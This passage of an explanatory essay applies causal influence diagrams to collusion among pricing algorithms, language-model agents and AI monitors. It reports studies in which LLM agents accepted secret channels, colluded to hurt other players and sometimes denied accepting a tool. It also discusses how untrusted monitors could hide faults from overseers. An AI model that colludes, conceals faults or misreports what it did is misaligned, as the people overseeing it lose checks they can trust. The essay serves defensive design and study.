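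$$V-W=(1-q)\,\bigl(2+\delta(V-W)\bigr)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta\ge\frac{1}{2(1-q)}$$

If one round in ten is a slump, the discount factor must be at least about 0.56. If half of the rounds are slumps, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Under this rule, the first slump also ends the high prices for good, although nobody cheated. A 1984 model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter instead uses price wars that end after a set time.

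Deleting the feed can therefore help where sales are noisy, because it makes cheating harder to recognise. To rule out this kind of collusion entirely, the designer would also have to remove the path through sales, but a seller that ignores its sales can't learn what customers are willing to pay.

### Algorithms that learned to punish

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms could keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Two programs set prices in a simulated market, observed both prices from the previous round and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most over time. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that the algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Margins alone don't show what linked the stations' prices. The algorithms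 might have learned to respond to each other, for example, or the stations might have bought the same software.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) examines the strategies themselves, mainly to help regulators recognise collusive ones. It simplifies Calvano's market to three prices: competitive, monopoly and the midpoint between them. Each seller sees only the last pair of prices, so its strategy sets a price to charge after each of the nine possible pairs. A strategy graph has a node for each pair and an arrow from it to the pair that comes next. This differs from an influence diagram, which shows that past prices can affect present ones but not how.

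The simplified market has 101 equilibria across all discount factors. Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify them by where prices settle from the largest connected group of starting points. Prices settle at the competitive price in 28 equilibria, at the midpoint in 48, and at the monopoly price in 25. At the midpoint, profits are 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the competitive equilibrium that the researchers illustrate, the sellers go straight to the competitive price from any starting point. In the collusive ones, after a seller undercuts, both sellers charge the competitive price for one round and then return to the higher price.

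Even in the competitive group, 27 of the 28 equilibria have sellers that start at some price above the competitive level stay there, because any undercutting would lead to low prices forever, the same threat as in the derivation above. Only one of the 101 equilibria has no such lasting price. These counts don't show how likely sellers are to end up in each equilibrium, and not all of the equilibria exist at the same discount factor.

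Eschenbaum and Meylahn also ran Calvano's learning algorithm 1,800 times with 15 prices. They measured profits on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. The average was 0.20 when the discount factor was 0.1, 0.23 when it was 0.5, 0.34 when it was 0.7 and 0.65 when it was 0.95. More patient sellers colluded more, as the derivation would suggest, though without a sharp threshold. (The threshold of 0.5 applies only to the payoffs in the pricing dilemma.)

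They then paired sellers that had learned in separate runs at a discount factor of 0.95. Average profits fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Each seller could still see past prices and still had a strategy that had worked with its old rival, but the two strategies no longer had a shared training run as a common cause. For these algorithms, collusion depended on a shared history of learning as well as the path through past prices.

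### One pricing service for rival firms

Rival firms may also coordinate through a service that advises all of them. Suppose a service recommends high prices to both sellers in the dilemma, but each sets its own price and they meet only once. A seller that expects the other to follow the recommendation can earn 5 by ignoring it, instead of 3 by following it. A common cause of both decisions therefore can't keep prices high by itself if the sellers choose freely and won't meet again.

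The result changes if the service sets the prices. A service that maximises its clients' combined profit prices high for both, and each seller only decides whether to join. If the service always priced high, a seller could leave, undercut the remaining client and earn 5. If it instead sees who has joined and prices low for any client whose rival has not, a seller that leaves earns 1, while one that stays earns 3. Both joining is therefore an equilibrium, and prices are high even in a single round. The information arrow from each seller's decision to join sustains high prices here, as the record of past prices did before.

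The best-known dispute over such a service concerns RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents. Landlords enter data such as their rents and occupancy. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that renters sued, alleging that the software also used sensitive data from competing landlords. In a causal graph of these allegations, paths run from one landlord's private data through the software to another's rent. The software's method is also a common cause of the rents that its clients charge.

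In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina approved a settlement between the US Justice Department and RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage has to stop using confidential data from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents but doesn't have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). This term, one of several in the judgment, removes the path through private data. On its own, it doesn't remove the common cause, since clients can still receive recommendations from the same method, and it doesn't hide rents that rivals advertise publicly. It could still make coordination harder, as slumps do, by giving each landlord a less precise view of its rivals. The government told the court that the settlement fully resolves the problem, despite criticism from a group that favours stronger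 enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

In October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about \$360 million with dozens of landlords in the renters' own lawsuit, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026). Realtid reports that 41 companies settled and that they deny doing anything illegal. It also reports that the settlements don't cover RealPage, so the case against it continues. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) has a headline that suggests the whole case is over, which is hard to reconcile with Realtid's account.

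Governments have also settled with landlords. The property manager Willow Bridge settled in the federal case (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*), and the District of Columbia agreed to settlements worth \$9.3 million with two landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). North Carolina's case was still active after the Justice Department settled with RealPage. The state alleges that landlords used the software for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

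Settlements without an admission of wrongdoing don't establish that the landlords colluded. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite research by Calder-Wang and Kim that links shared pricing software to higher rents during economic recoveries. But software that predicts demand well might raise rents in a recovery without coordination. To check the second condition, we would need to compare these rents with what landlords would have charged if each had used separate, equally good software.

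### Private channels between language models

Two studies from 2026 gave some language-model agents a private channel and compared them with agents that had none. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which all the agents are supposed to maximise a joint score. In one task, agents with different skills each claim a software job, and the score falls if two claim the same one. All the agents could write to a public channel, and in the test condition two randomly chosen agents could also write to each other privately. The agents' instructions did not suggest that they should collude. The study tested 19 models with and without the private channel, using the same ten random seeds.

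The study measured collusion in both messages and actions. A judge model rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion, and the private channel raised the rating by 0.51 points on average (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). For actions, the study calculated how much each agent lost by not making its own best choice, given what everyone else did. The pair's "coalition advantage" is how much less its members lost than the other agents. This advantage rose by 0.31 on average, but the 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the study found no reliable gain for the pair.

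The abstract says that most models show a propensity to collude when they have a private channel. The evidence for this is weak. The pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but chance alone would produce nine or ten. In the unprompted private message that the paper prints as an example, one agent tells the other which job it is taking and suggests avoiding duplicates, which helps the whole group. GPT-4.1-mini did show a significant gain of 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30) in a larger test with 50 seeds. But Nakamura and colleagues chose that model because it had already shown a large effect, and they describe the result as exploratory. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

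When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, its advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. The channel was the same, but the pair's goal now differed from the group's. The outcome also depended on which decisions the colluding agents controlled. In a hospital task, colluding groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies could usually favour themselves while leaving the joint score about the same. Groups of departments alone were less successful.

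Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, used games in which agents compete. In Liar's Bar, four players take turns to put down cards face-down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. From game 20 of a 50-game series, two of the players had either a private channel or a shared secret hint. The hint told them not to challenge each other. In a diagram, the channel adds message arrows between the two allies, while the hint is a common cause of their decisions. The rules and rewards stayed the same. The average scores per game, over three series with four small open-weight models, were:

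| Condition | Allies before | Allies after | Others before | Others after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 8.4 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Private channel | 10.3 | 31.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Shared hint | 11.9 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

In the row without a tool, the "allies" are the same two models, though they never formed an alliance. Cliff's delta, an effect size that runs from −1 to 1, compares the games before and after the change. For the allies' scores it was 0.59 with the channel, 0.30 with the hint and 0.01 without a tool. With the channel, the rate at which allies challenged other players' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and 73.7% of their private messages included an agreement not to challenge each other. Zeng and Rudzicz treat their significance tests as exploratory because successive games share a history and so are not independent.

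They use a definition of collusion from Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), which requires every ally to gain and everyone else to lose. In Liar's Bar, the other players' scores didn't fall, but these players were worse off in rank because the allies pulled much further ahead. The experiment therefore counts as collusion only if the designer uses rank rather than points as the payoff in the utility node.

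The harm is clearer in the second game, Cleanup, where players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also freeze one another for several steps. After two allies got a private channel, the other two players' average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32. In the same games without a tool, it rose from 5.33 to 5.84. With the shared hint, it fell from 6.19 to 0.06. The allies kept earning points.

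The two studies' results differ roughly as we would expect from the three conditions. A private channel adds the same arrows in both, but Nakamura and colleagues' agents shared a goal and had little reason to work against the group, while Zeng and Rudzicz's agents could gain at the others' expense. The studies also used different models and instructions, so the payoffs may not explain all the difference.

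Zeng and Rudzicz's agents could refuse the tools, which the standard offer described as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When a more neutral description left out the unfairness, these two accepted the two tools between 49% and 100% of the time. They accepted harmless tools with similarly neutral descriptions at most 37% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. An alliance also needed the partner's agreement. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a private channel, but only 30% of its alliances went ahead, because it usually invited Claude, which refused.

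Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, accepted the neutrally described channel every time if the prompt didn't mention an evaluator. Three of the four later denied in some trials that they had accepted a tool, almost always when the questioner could see their answer but not the record. A diagram drawn before launch may therefore lack a message arrow that the agents add later by accepting a new tool, and the agents may not admit to having the tool.

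## A monitor and the model it watches

Companies use one AI model to check another because people don't have time to read everything that a fast model writes. The check fails if the two models collude. An untrusted monitor is a monitor that might itself cooperate with the model it checks. Suppose that a working model writes programs, a monitor reports whether each one has a fault, and the principal relies on the report to accept or reject the program. The diagram has eight nodes:

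| Node | Kind | Arrows in from |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Chance | – |
| Program | Working model's decision | Task |
| Fault | Chance | Task, program |
| Report | Monitor's decision | Task, program |
| Acceptance | Principal's decision | Report |
| Principal's payoff | Utility | Fault, acceptance |
| Working model's payoff | Utility | Acceptance |
| Monitor's payoff | Utility | Fault, report |

The monitor's payoff is the score its developer used to train it, which here rewards accurate reports. The graph has no arrow from the program to the principal's decision, because a principal who read every program wouldn't need a monitor.

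Suppose one program in five has a fault. The principal gains 1 by accepting a sound program, loses 9 by accepting a faulty one, and gets 0 by rejecting either. Without a monitor, accepting everything would average −1, so the principal rejects everything and gets 0. With a perfect monitor, the principal averages 0.8. If the monitor misses one fault in ten and raises no false alarms, the average is 0.62. If the monitor always reports "no fault" and the principal believes it, the average is −1, which is worse than having no monitor.

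With these payoffs, the monitor has no reason to hide a fault. It could collude only if a path joined the two models' decisions or rules and both models gained from it at the principal's expense.

### What connects the two models

One such path exists from the start because the monitor has to read the program. If we delete that arrow, the monitor can still flag difficult tasks, but it can't tell a good program from a bad one written for the same task. If all tasks are equally difficult, its report is worthless and the principal is back to 0. A designer can leave out material that doesn't help the monitor find faults, but whatever remains still connects one model's decision to the other's. The designer therefore has to change something else to make collusion less likely without ending the monitoring.

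Shared memory or context is easier to remove. A monitor that reads the working model's earlier conversation may pick up its assumptions along with its evidence. If both models also remember past cases, they can return favours or punish reports, much as sellers can respond to past prices. Starting the monitor in a fresh session for each program deletes these paths.

The monitor should still get the same facts about the task as the working model. Koller and Milch's relevance test shows why. If the task and the program together determine whether there is a fault, the monitor's best report doesn't depend on the working model's rule. But if the working model also sees a customer's data that affects whether the program works, the monitor's best report depends on how the working model responds to data that the monitor can't see. The monitor is then in the same position as the hiring system in the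 job market.

The two models may also share training or even weights, the numbers set during training. In the mechanised diagram, this is a common cause with an arrow to each decision rule. Giving the monitor a fresh context does not remove it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models that judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, each in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written the answer. Across the six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it was the model's own as when it was another model's, after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. For a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, that would mean accepting 37% to 68% of its own.

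A monitor from a different family of models should therefore do better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often answers were right when a model had checked and accepted them. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from their own family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family.

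*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) varied both the session and the model. Reviewers looked for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. A fresh session of the same model did not do statistically significantly better than the original session. One fresh-session review plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by the same model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. The records for the same-model reviews are also poor, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

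Finally, the models' payoffs may rise together. Suppose a company trains both models on how often customers accept the finished programs. This adds an arrow from acceptance to the monitor's payoff, so both models gain when the monitor hides a fault. If the monitor gets 1 for each accepted program, its reward for correctly reporting a fault has to be above 1 for it to gain more by reporting the fault than by hiding it. The company could also create a shared interest through selection, for example by testing many pairs of models and keeping the pair with the fewest alarms.

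### Missing the same fault without colluding

A monitor can also stay silent because it didn't notice the fault. If the working model made the mistake because of a gap in its training, a monitor with the same gap will probably miss it. The principal loses as much as it would from collusion, but neither model gains from the silence.

The two problems need different fixes. Better payoffs can give a monitor a reason to report what it finds, but they can't make it find faults it is unable to recognise. One way to tell the problems apart is to retrain the monitor with a higher reward for finding faults, while leaving its information unchanged. If it then reports many more faults of the same kind, it could probably find them before. This still wouldn't prove collusion, because the monitor might not have been trying hard enough.

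The damage from shared errors depends on their correlation. If two checks miss faults with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When each misses a fault with the same probability $p$, this simplifies to $p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$. If each misses 10% of faults, both miss 1% of them when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, where the second check catches no fault that the first missed.

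Repeating the check may not help much either. Suppose a monitor can never recognise 5% of faults and misses each of the others with probability 5.3%, so that it misses 10% overall. Two runs would miss 5.3% of all faults between them, and ten runs would still miss 5%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses repeated checks with shared blind spots. It recommends measuring the checks on the working model's own errors, because a monitor that is excellent at finding random errors may still miss the ones this model tends to make.

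### How alike models' errors are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model it judged. Their measure takes the agreement between two models, including agreement on the same wrong answer, and subtracts what their accuracy alone would produce:

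$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models might get higher scores anyway, but when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

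Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They caution that these are correlations. To establish a cause, someone would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A designer who uses models from two suppliers to make them independent may therefore overlook a common cause.

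The same problem appears with newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, close to the 7.4 that the formula above gives for an error rate of 8%. Across all the leading models in the study, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for pairs from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 for pairs within Google's Gemini family.

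Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open-weight ones, at 0.07. Suppose a leading model, wrong 11% of the time, makes each choice and another model checks it. With the study's average error rates and correlations, a second leading model would miss about 48% of the first one's errors, while a small model, wrong 34% of the time, would miss about 43%. But the small model would also object to about 33% of the correct choices, compared with 6% for the second leading model, so the principal would have to deal with about five times as many false alarms.

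Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If $n$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide roughly as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, so the nine provide about as much information as 2.2 independent models. Even an unlimited number with that correlation would provide only as much as about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

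*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a principal without the answer key wouldn't know which one to believe.

These studies mostly use questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas a monitor might have to look for faults in a long program. Some of the correlation may also come from doubtful answer keys. Kohli treats the majority view of 100 people as correct, even on sentences that many of them read differently, so models that all disagree with the majority may share a reasonable reading. The results still give a designer good reason not to assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

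### Paying a supervisor to be honest

Economists have studied supervisors who can see a problem but have a reason to hide it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The principal sees how much the agent produces, but can't tell whether a low result comes from a difficult job or a lack of effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easy, and can hide this proof but can't forge it. The agent would then like to pay the supervisor to report finding nothing.

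Suppose concealment is worth 10 to the agent, and half of any side payment is lost because the two must make it secretly. The agent will pay up to 10, of which the supervisor receives 5, so the principal must pay the supervisor at least 5 for an honest report. If the supervisor finds proof in one case out of five, this reward costs the principal an average of 1 per case. The principal could also lower the required reward by making concealment less valuable to the agent or side payments harder to make.

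An agent might instead pay the supervisor not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this kind of bribe. In our example, preventing a search would be worth 2 to the agent on average, because there is a one-in-five chance that the supervisor would find proof worth 10 to conceal. The supervisor would receive up to 1 from the bribe. If looking costs the supervisor 0.5, the principal must pay it an average of at least 1.5 per case to look and report honestly. Since the supervisor finds proof in only one case out of five, the reward for each report has to rise from 5 to 7.5, or by less if looking costs less.

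The economists Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée added an outside auditor in a 1993 model. Unlike the inside auditor (the supervisor), who may collude with the agent, the outside auditor doesn't collude. It is more expensive, though, so the principal may call it in only some of the time. Suppose the principal pays no reward for reports, sends the outside auditor to one in five of the cases where the supervisor reports nothing, and fines the supervisor 20 for hidden proof. The agent now gets away with concealment only 80% of the time, so it will pay at most 8, and the supervisor will receive at most 4. The expected fine is also 4, which is just enough to deter the supervisor.

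If the supervisor is honest, it reports nothing in 80% of cases, so the principal audits 16% of all cases. Auditing is cheaper than paying a reward of 5 for each report if an audit costs less than 6.25.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Rewards and penalties can work on AI systems that learn from them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a pricing simulation by Chica and colleagues in which the algorithms learned to collude. The researchers penalised prices above the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. The algorithms learned partly from the penalty, so they didn't need to understand it as a punishment.

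But an AI monitor may share the working model's aims without any payment. Suppose the monitor is a copy of the working model and also values concealment at 10. The reward for an honest report would then have to be at least 10, twice as much as in the example with side payments, because no value is lost in a transfer. Making side payments harder would have no effect. The copies wouldn't need to reach an agreement either, since the common cause of their rules could lead both to act on the same aim.

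Rewards promised after training may also have no effect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction" once training has ended. The agent then follows a fixed rule and receives no reward, though it may still act as if it were pursuing its training reward. A designer who adds a bonus to the monitor's utility node therefore has to retrain the monitor or check that it already responds to such offers.

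Some human safeguards depend on features AI models lack. Idowu and colleagues note that regulators rotate staff so that nobody becomes too close to the companies they oversee. Replacing a monitor with another copy of itself removes any memory of past cases, but the new copy still shares its weights with the working model. Penalties can also fail, because a developer can slightly alter a model with a bad record and launch it as a new one.

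An outside auditor remains useful, but for AI it must not gain from concealment, and its errors must be independent of the monitor's. If the auditor and the monitor each miss 10% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor will miss 55% of the faults that the monitor missed.

Unlike the supervisor in Tirole's model, who can't forge proof, a language model can easily raise a false alarm. A monitor that earns 5 for every alarm would earn the most by reporting a fault in every program. The reward therefore has to depend on whether someone can confirm the fault, so the monitor's payoff in our diagram has an arrow from the fault as well as from the report.

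### Giving the models opposed payoffs

A designer can also try to remove the shared gain by setting the models against each other. Everitt and colleagues diagram several proposals for safe AI, including debate, in which two systems argue over the best answer to a user's question. Each system's statements are decision nodes, and later statements can respond to earlier ones. The statements influence the user's judgement, which determines both systems' rewards. Only the system that convinces the user gets a reward. The user can therefore reward an answer without waiting to see whether it is right, although the more convincing answer may still be wrong.

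If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the total is always 1, so the debaters can't gain as a pair, even over repeated debates. Suppose two equally good debaters agree to take turns winning without exposing each other's errors. The one due to lose can expose the other's errors and win that debate, then compete honestly in every later debate and win half of them on average, whatever the other does. The threat of honest competition doesn't deter this the way the threat of a price war deters the sellers, because a debater does about as well competing honestly as taking turns.

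However, even a small shared gain can undo this. Suppose that each debater also gains $g$ whenever they mislead the user together, and that they remember past debates. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the debater whose turn it is to lose will keep to the agreement if

$$\frac{g}{1-\delta}+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta^2}\;\ge\;1+\frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta)}$$

The left side is the value of taking turns, starting with a loss. The right side is the value of winning now and competing honestly afterwards. If the discount factor is 0.9 and a win is worth 1, a shared gain of about 0.08 per debate is enough to make taking turns the better option. Opposed rewards in the diagram are therefore reassuring only if the models don't also have a common aim that the diagram leaves out. Deleting their memory of past debates would remove the path that sustains this agreement, but copies with a strong enough common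 aim might still cooperate in a single debate. Hammond and colleagues list collusion among the risks for safety schemes that set AI systems against each other.

Giving debaters opposed payoffs doesn't remove their shared blind spots either, because a debater can't expose an error it doesn't detect, however much it would gain by doing so.

### Using many different models

Eric Drexler, who proposed building advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, argues that designers can make collusion difficult. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of his proposal, each service has its own decision and utility nodes, and some services use the output of others. They caution that such a collection doesn't naturally fit a diagram built around individual agents, because the system as a whole may do things that no single service can.

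According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion tends to get harder as AI systems differ more in their knowledge, abilities, situations and roles, especially if some roles are adversarial, like an auditor's. Adding systems can also make it harder, because more of them have to cooperate. Drexler, who returned to the argument in 2022, thinks developers can easily create these conditions and already have practical reasons to do so.

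A simple example shows how much the number of systems could matter. Suppose that each monitor reports one in five of the faults that the group would like to hide, and that the principal investigates every report. If the monitors act independently, five of them all stay silent on 33% of these faults, and 20 of them on about 1%. But 20 identical copies that respond in the same way to the same program all stay silent on 80%, the same as a single monitor. Drexler's argument therefore needs the systems to be different, and the studies of correlated errors suggest that this is harder to achieve than choosing several suppliers. (Those studies measured mistakes, though, and models that make similar mistakes don't necessarily share aims.)

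The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that if many systems far more intelligent than people could all do better by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to stop them. His objection depends on such a joint gain existing, which Drexler's design is meant to prevent. But Drexler doesn't prove that the design would succeed against systems of that kind, and the debate example shows that even a small remaining shared gain could be enough for systems to cooperate. A large group with different training, separate memories and narrow tasks seems safer than two general-purpose debaters who meet repeatedly, but a designer would still need evidence that the systems differ in the ways that matter.

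## Checking a design before it is built: a worked example

A monitor and the model it watches are usually part of a larger system, where a change that fixes one failure can cause another. The designer therefore has to check the whole diagram, and check it again after each change. The following procedure puts the earlier tests in order:

1. List every decision and what the agent observes before making it.
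2. Add every payoff, including those of people or companies that make no decisions.
3. Add the common causes of the decision rules, such as a shared model.
4. Compute the relevance graph.
5. Check every pair of agents for each of the three failures.
6. Put numbers on the pairs that the check flags, and solve them.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every proposed change, looking for all three failures each time.

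### Five agents on a purchasing portal

A company buys parts every day through an online portal that it runs itself. Two purchasing agents, which are copies of one model, read the day's request and each decide whether to send an order. Exactly one of them should send it. If both do or neither does, a clerk corrects the mistake by the evening, so the sellers still sell the usual amount, but the company loses the 1 point that a clean order is worth.

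Two rival sellers each have an agent on the portal that sets a high or low price every morning. A checker, built on the same model as the purchasers, compares each order with the request and reports any fault, such as a wrong part number.

| Agents | What they observe | Their payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two purchasers | The request | 1 each if exactly one of them orders, otherwise 0 |
| Two sellers | Their own costs | The pricing dilemma: 3 each if both price high, 1 each if both price low, 5 and 0 if one undercuts the other |
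| Checker | The request and the orders | 1 for a correct report |

The company makes no decisions in this diagram, but it needs a utility node. It gains 1 from a clean order and loses something if a fault gets through. It also takes the customers' place in the pricing dilemma, so it loses 6 if both sellers price high, 4 if one does, and nothing if neither does.

The contract has a 10% chance of ending after each day. The portal handles deliveries, and it sends the sellers their accounts only when the contract ends, so until then neither seller's agent can work out the other's price from its own sales.

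For step 3, the shared model is a common cause of the rules of the two purchasers and the checker. The sellers' rules may also have a common cause, because both sellers could rent the same pricing service. The company doesn't know whether they do, so this arrow gets a question mark.

Five decision rules make 20 ordered pairs, only four of which get an arrow under the relevance test. The purchasers' rules are relevant to each other, and so are the sellers' rules. The checker's rule has no arrows in either direction. The checker observes the request and the orders, which together determine whether there is a fault, and its report affects only its own payoff and the company's.

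The ten pairs of agents fall into a few groups:

| Pair | Pattern | Missing label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two purchasers | Each decision reaches the other's payoff, and there are two best plans that don't mix | Whether their payoffs are identical (yes) | Miscoordination |
| The two sellers, on one day | Each decision reaches the other's payoff | The direction of each effect (undercutting helps the seller and hurts its rival) | Conflict, which benefits the company |
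| The two sellers, over many days | No path from one seller's past prices to the other's decisions | The company's payoff (it falls when prices rise), and whether the sellers share a pricing service (unknown) | Collusion only if they share a service |
| Either purchaser and the checker | The checker reads the orders, and both use the same model | Whether both gain if the checker hides a fault (not as drawn) | No collusion as drawn, but they may share blind spots |
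| Either seller and any of the company's agents | No path | Whether a seller can message or reward the company's agents (not as drawn) | No failure as drawn |

The orders also affect the checker's score, since some faults are harder to spot than others. But the checker's report doesn't affect the purchasers' payoff, so there is no loop between the checker and the purchasers, and no conflict if the agents choose well.

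Only two pairs need solving. As the restart example showed, two copies that see the same thing can get at most 0.5 when exactly one of them has to act. The sellers both price low and get 1 each. Both would prefer to price high, but the company would then lose 6, so the designer should leave this conflict alone. The company's total, leaving faults aside, is 0.5 a day.

### A board with roles, and a board with prices

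The purchasers need something that tells them apart. The designer proposes a board on the portal that labels one purchaser "first" and the other "second" each day, with an instruction that only the first orders. This raises the purchasers' result from 0.5 to 1. The portal already stores the sellers' past prices, so the designer adds those to the board too, in case the purchasers find them useful. Both purchasers and both sellers can read the board.

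The prices are harmless to the purchasers, but they add an information arrow from each seller's past prices to the other seller's next decision. Threats of a price war depend on this path. The contract has a 90% chance of continuing each day, so the discount factor is at least 0.9 if the sellers value tomorrow's money as much as today's. This is well above the 0.5 they need to keep both prices high.

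There is also a scheme that an impatient pair of sellers could use. The sellers take turns, so that on each day one prices low and gets 5 while the other prices high and gets 0. The seller whose turn it is to get 0 could price low instead and get 1, but both would then price low from that day on. With a discount factor of $\delta$, it keeps to the scheme if

$$\frac{5\delta}{1-\delta^2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta\ge\tfrac14$$

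If the contract had a 60% chance of ending each day, the sellers couldn't keep both prices high, but they could still take turns charging the low price. The company would lose 4 a day instead of 6. A designer who looks only for two high prices would miss this scheme, because one price is low every day.

| Design | Purchasers' result | Loss from prices | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No board | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
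| Roles and past prices, sellers both price low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Roles and past prices, sellers take turns | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Roles and past prices, sellers both price high | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Roles only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The board with prices doesn't force the sellers to collude, since pricing low every day is still an equilibrium. But the company risks losing 6 to gain 0.5, so this board is better than no board only if the chance of high prices is below one in twelve. A board that shows only the roles has the same benefit without the added path. If the purchasers need past prices, the portal can show them to the purchasers and hide them from the sellers.

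The board with roles still needs a retest. Both sellers can read the roles, which makes the board a common cause of their prices. But it can't help them collude, because pricing low earns a seller more that day whatever the roles are, and neither seller can see whether the other has kept to an agreement. The board also creates no new conflict, because it doesn't change how any decision affects any payoff.

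However, the result of 1 requires that the purchasers share the rule that the first purchaser places the order, and that only the scheduling program can write on the board. If the designer added a box for notes, the sellers could use it to tell each other their prices.

The result also assumes that the sellers don't learn their sales during the contract. If they did, each could detect undercutting from its own sales, even with the prices removed from the board. If the same sellers bid for the next contract, the accounts from this one would form a path to their later prices, even if they had been held back during the contract. The designer would need to check that path separately.

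### Changing arrows, payoffs or common causes

A designer can add arrows, as the board does, or delete them, as hiding the past prices does. A designer can also change what the agents are rewarded for, or what their decision rules have in common.

Changing payoffs can turn one failure into another. Suppose the designer leaves out the board and instead pays each purchaser 1 on the days when it alone places the order. A purchaser now never does worse by ordering than by holding back, so both order every day and get 0. If each tossed a coin instead, each would average 0.25, so the outcome is off the Pareto frontier. Because the purchasers' payoffs are also no longer identical, the miscoordination has become conflict. The company's result falls from 0.5 to 0.

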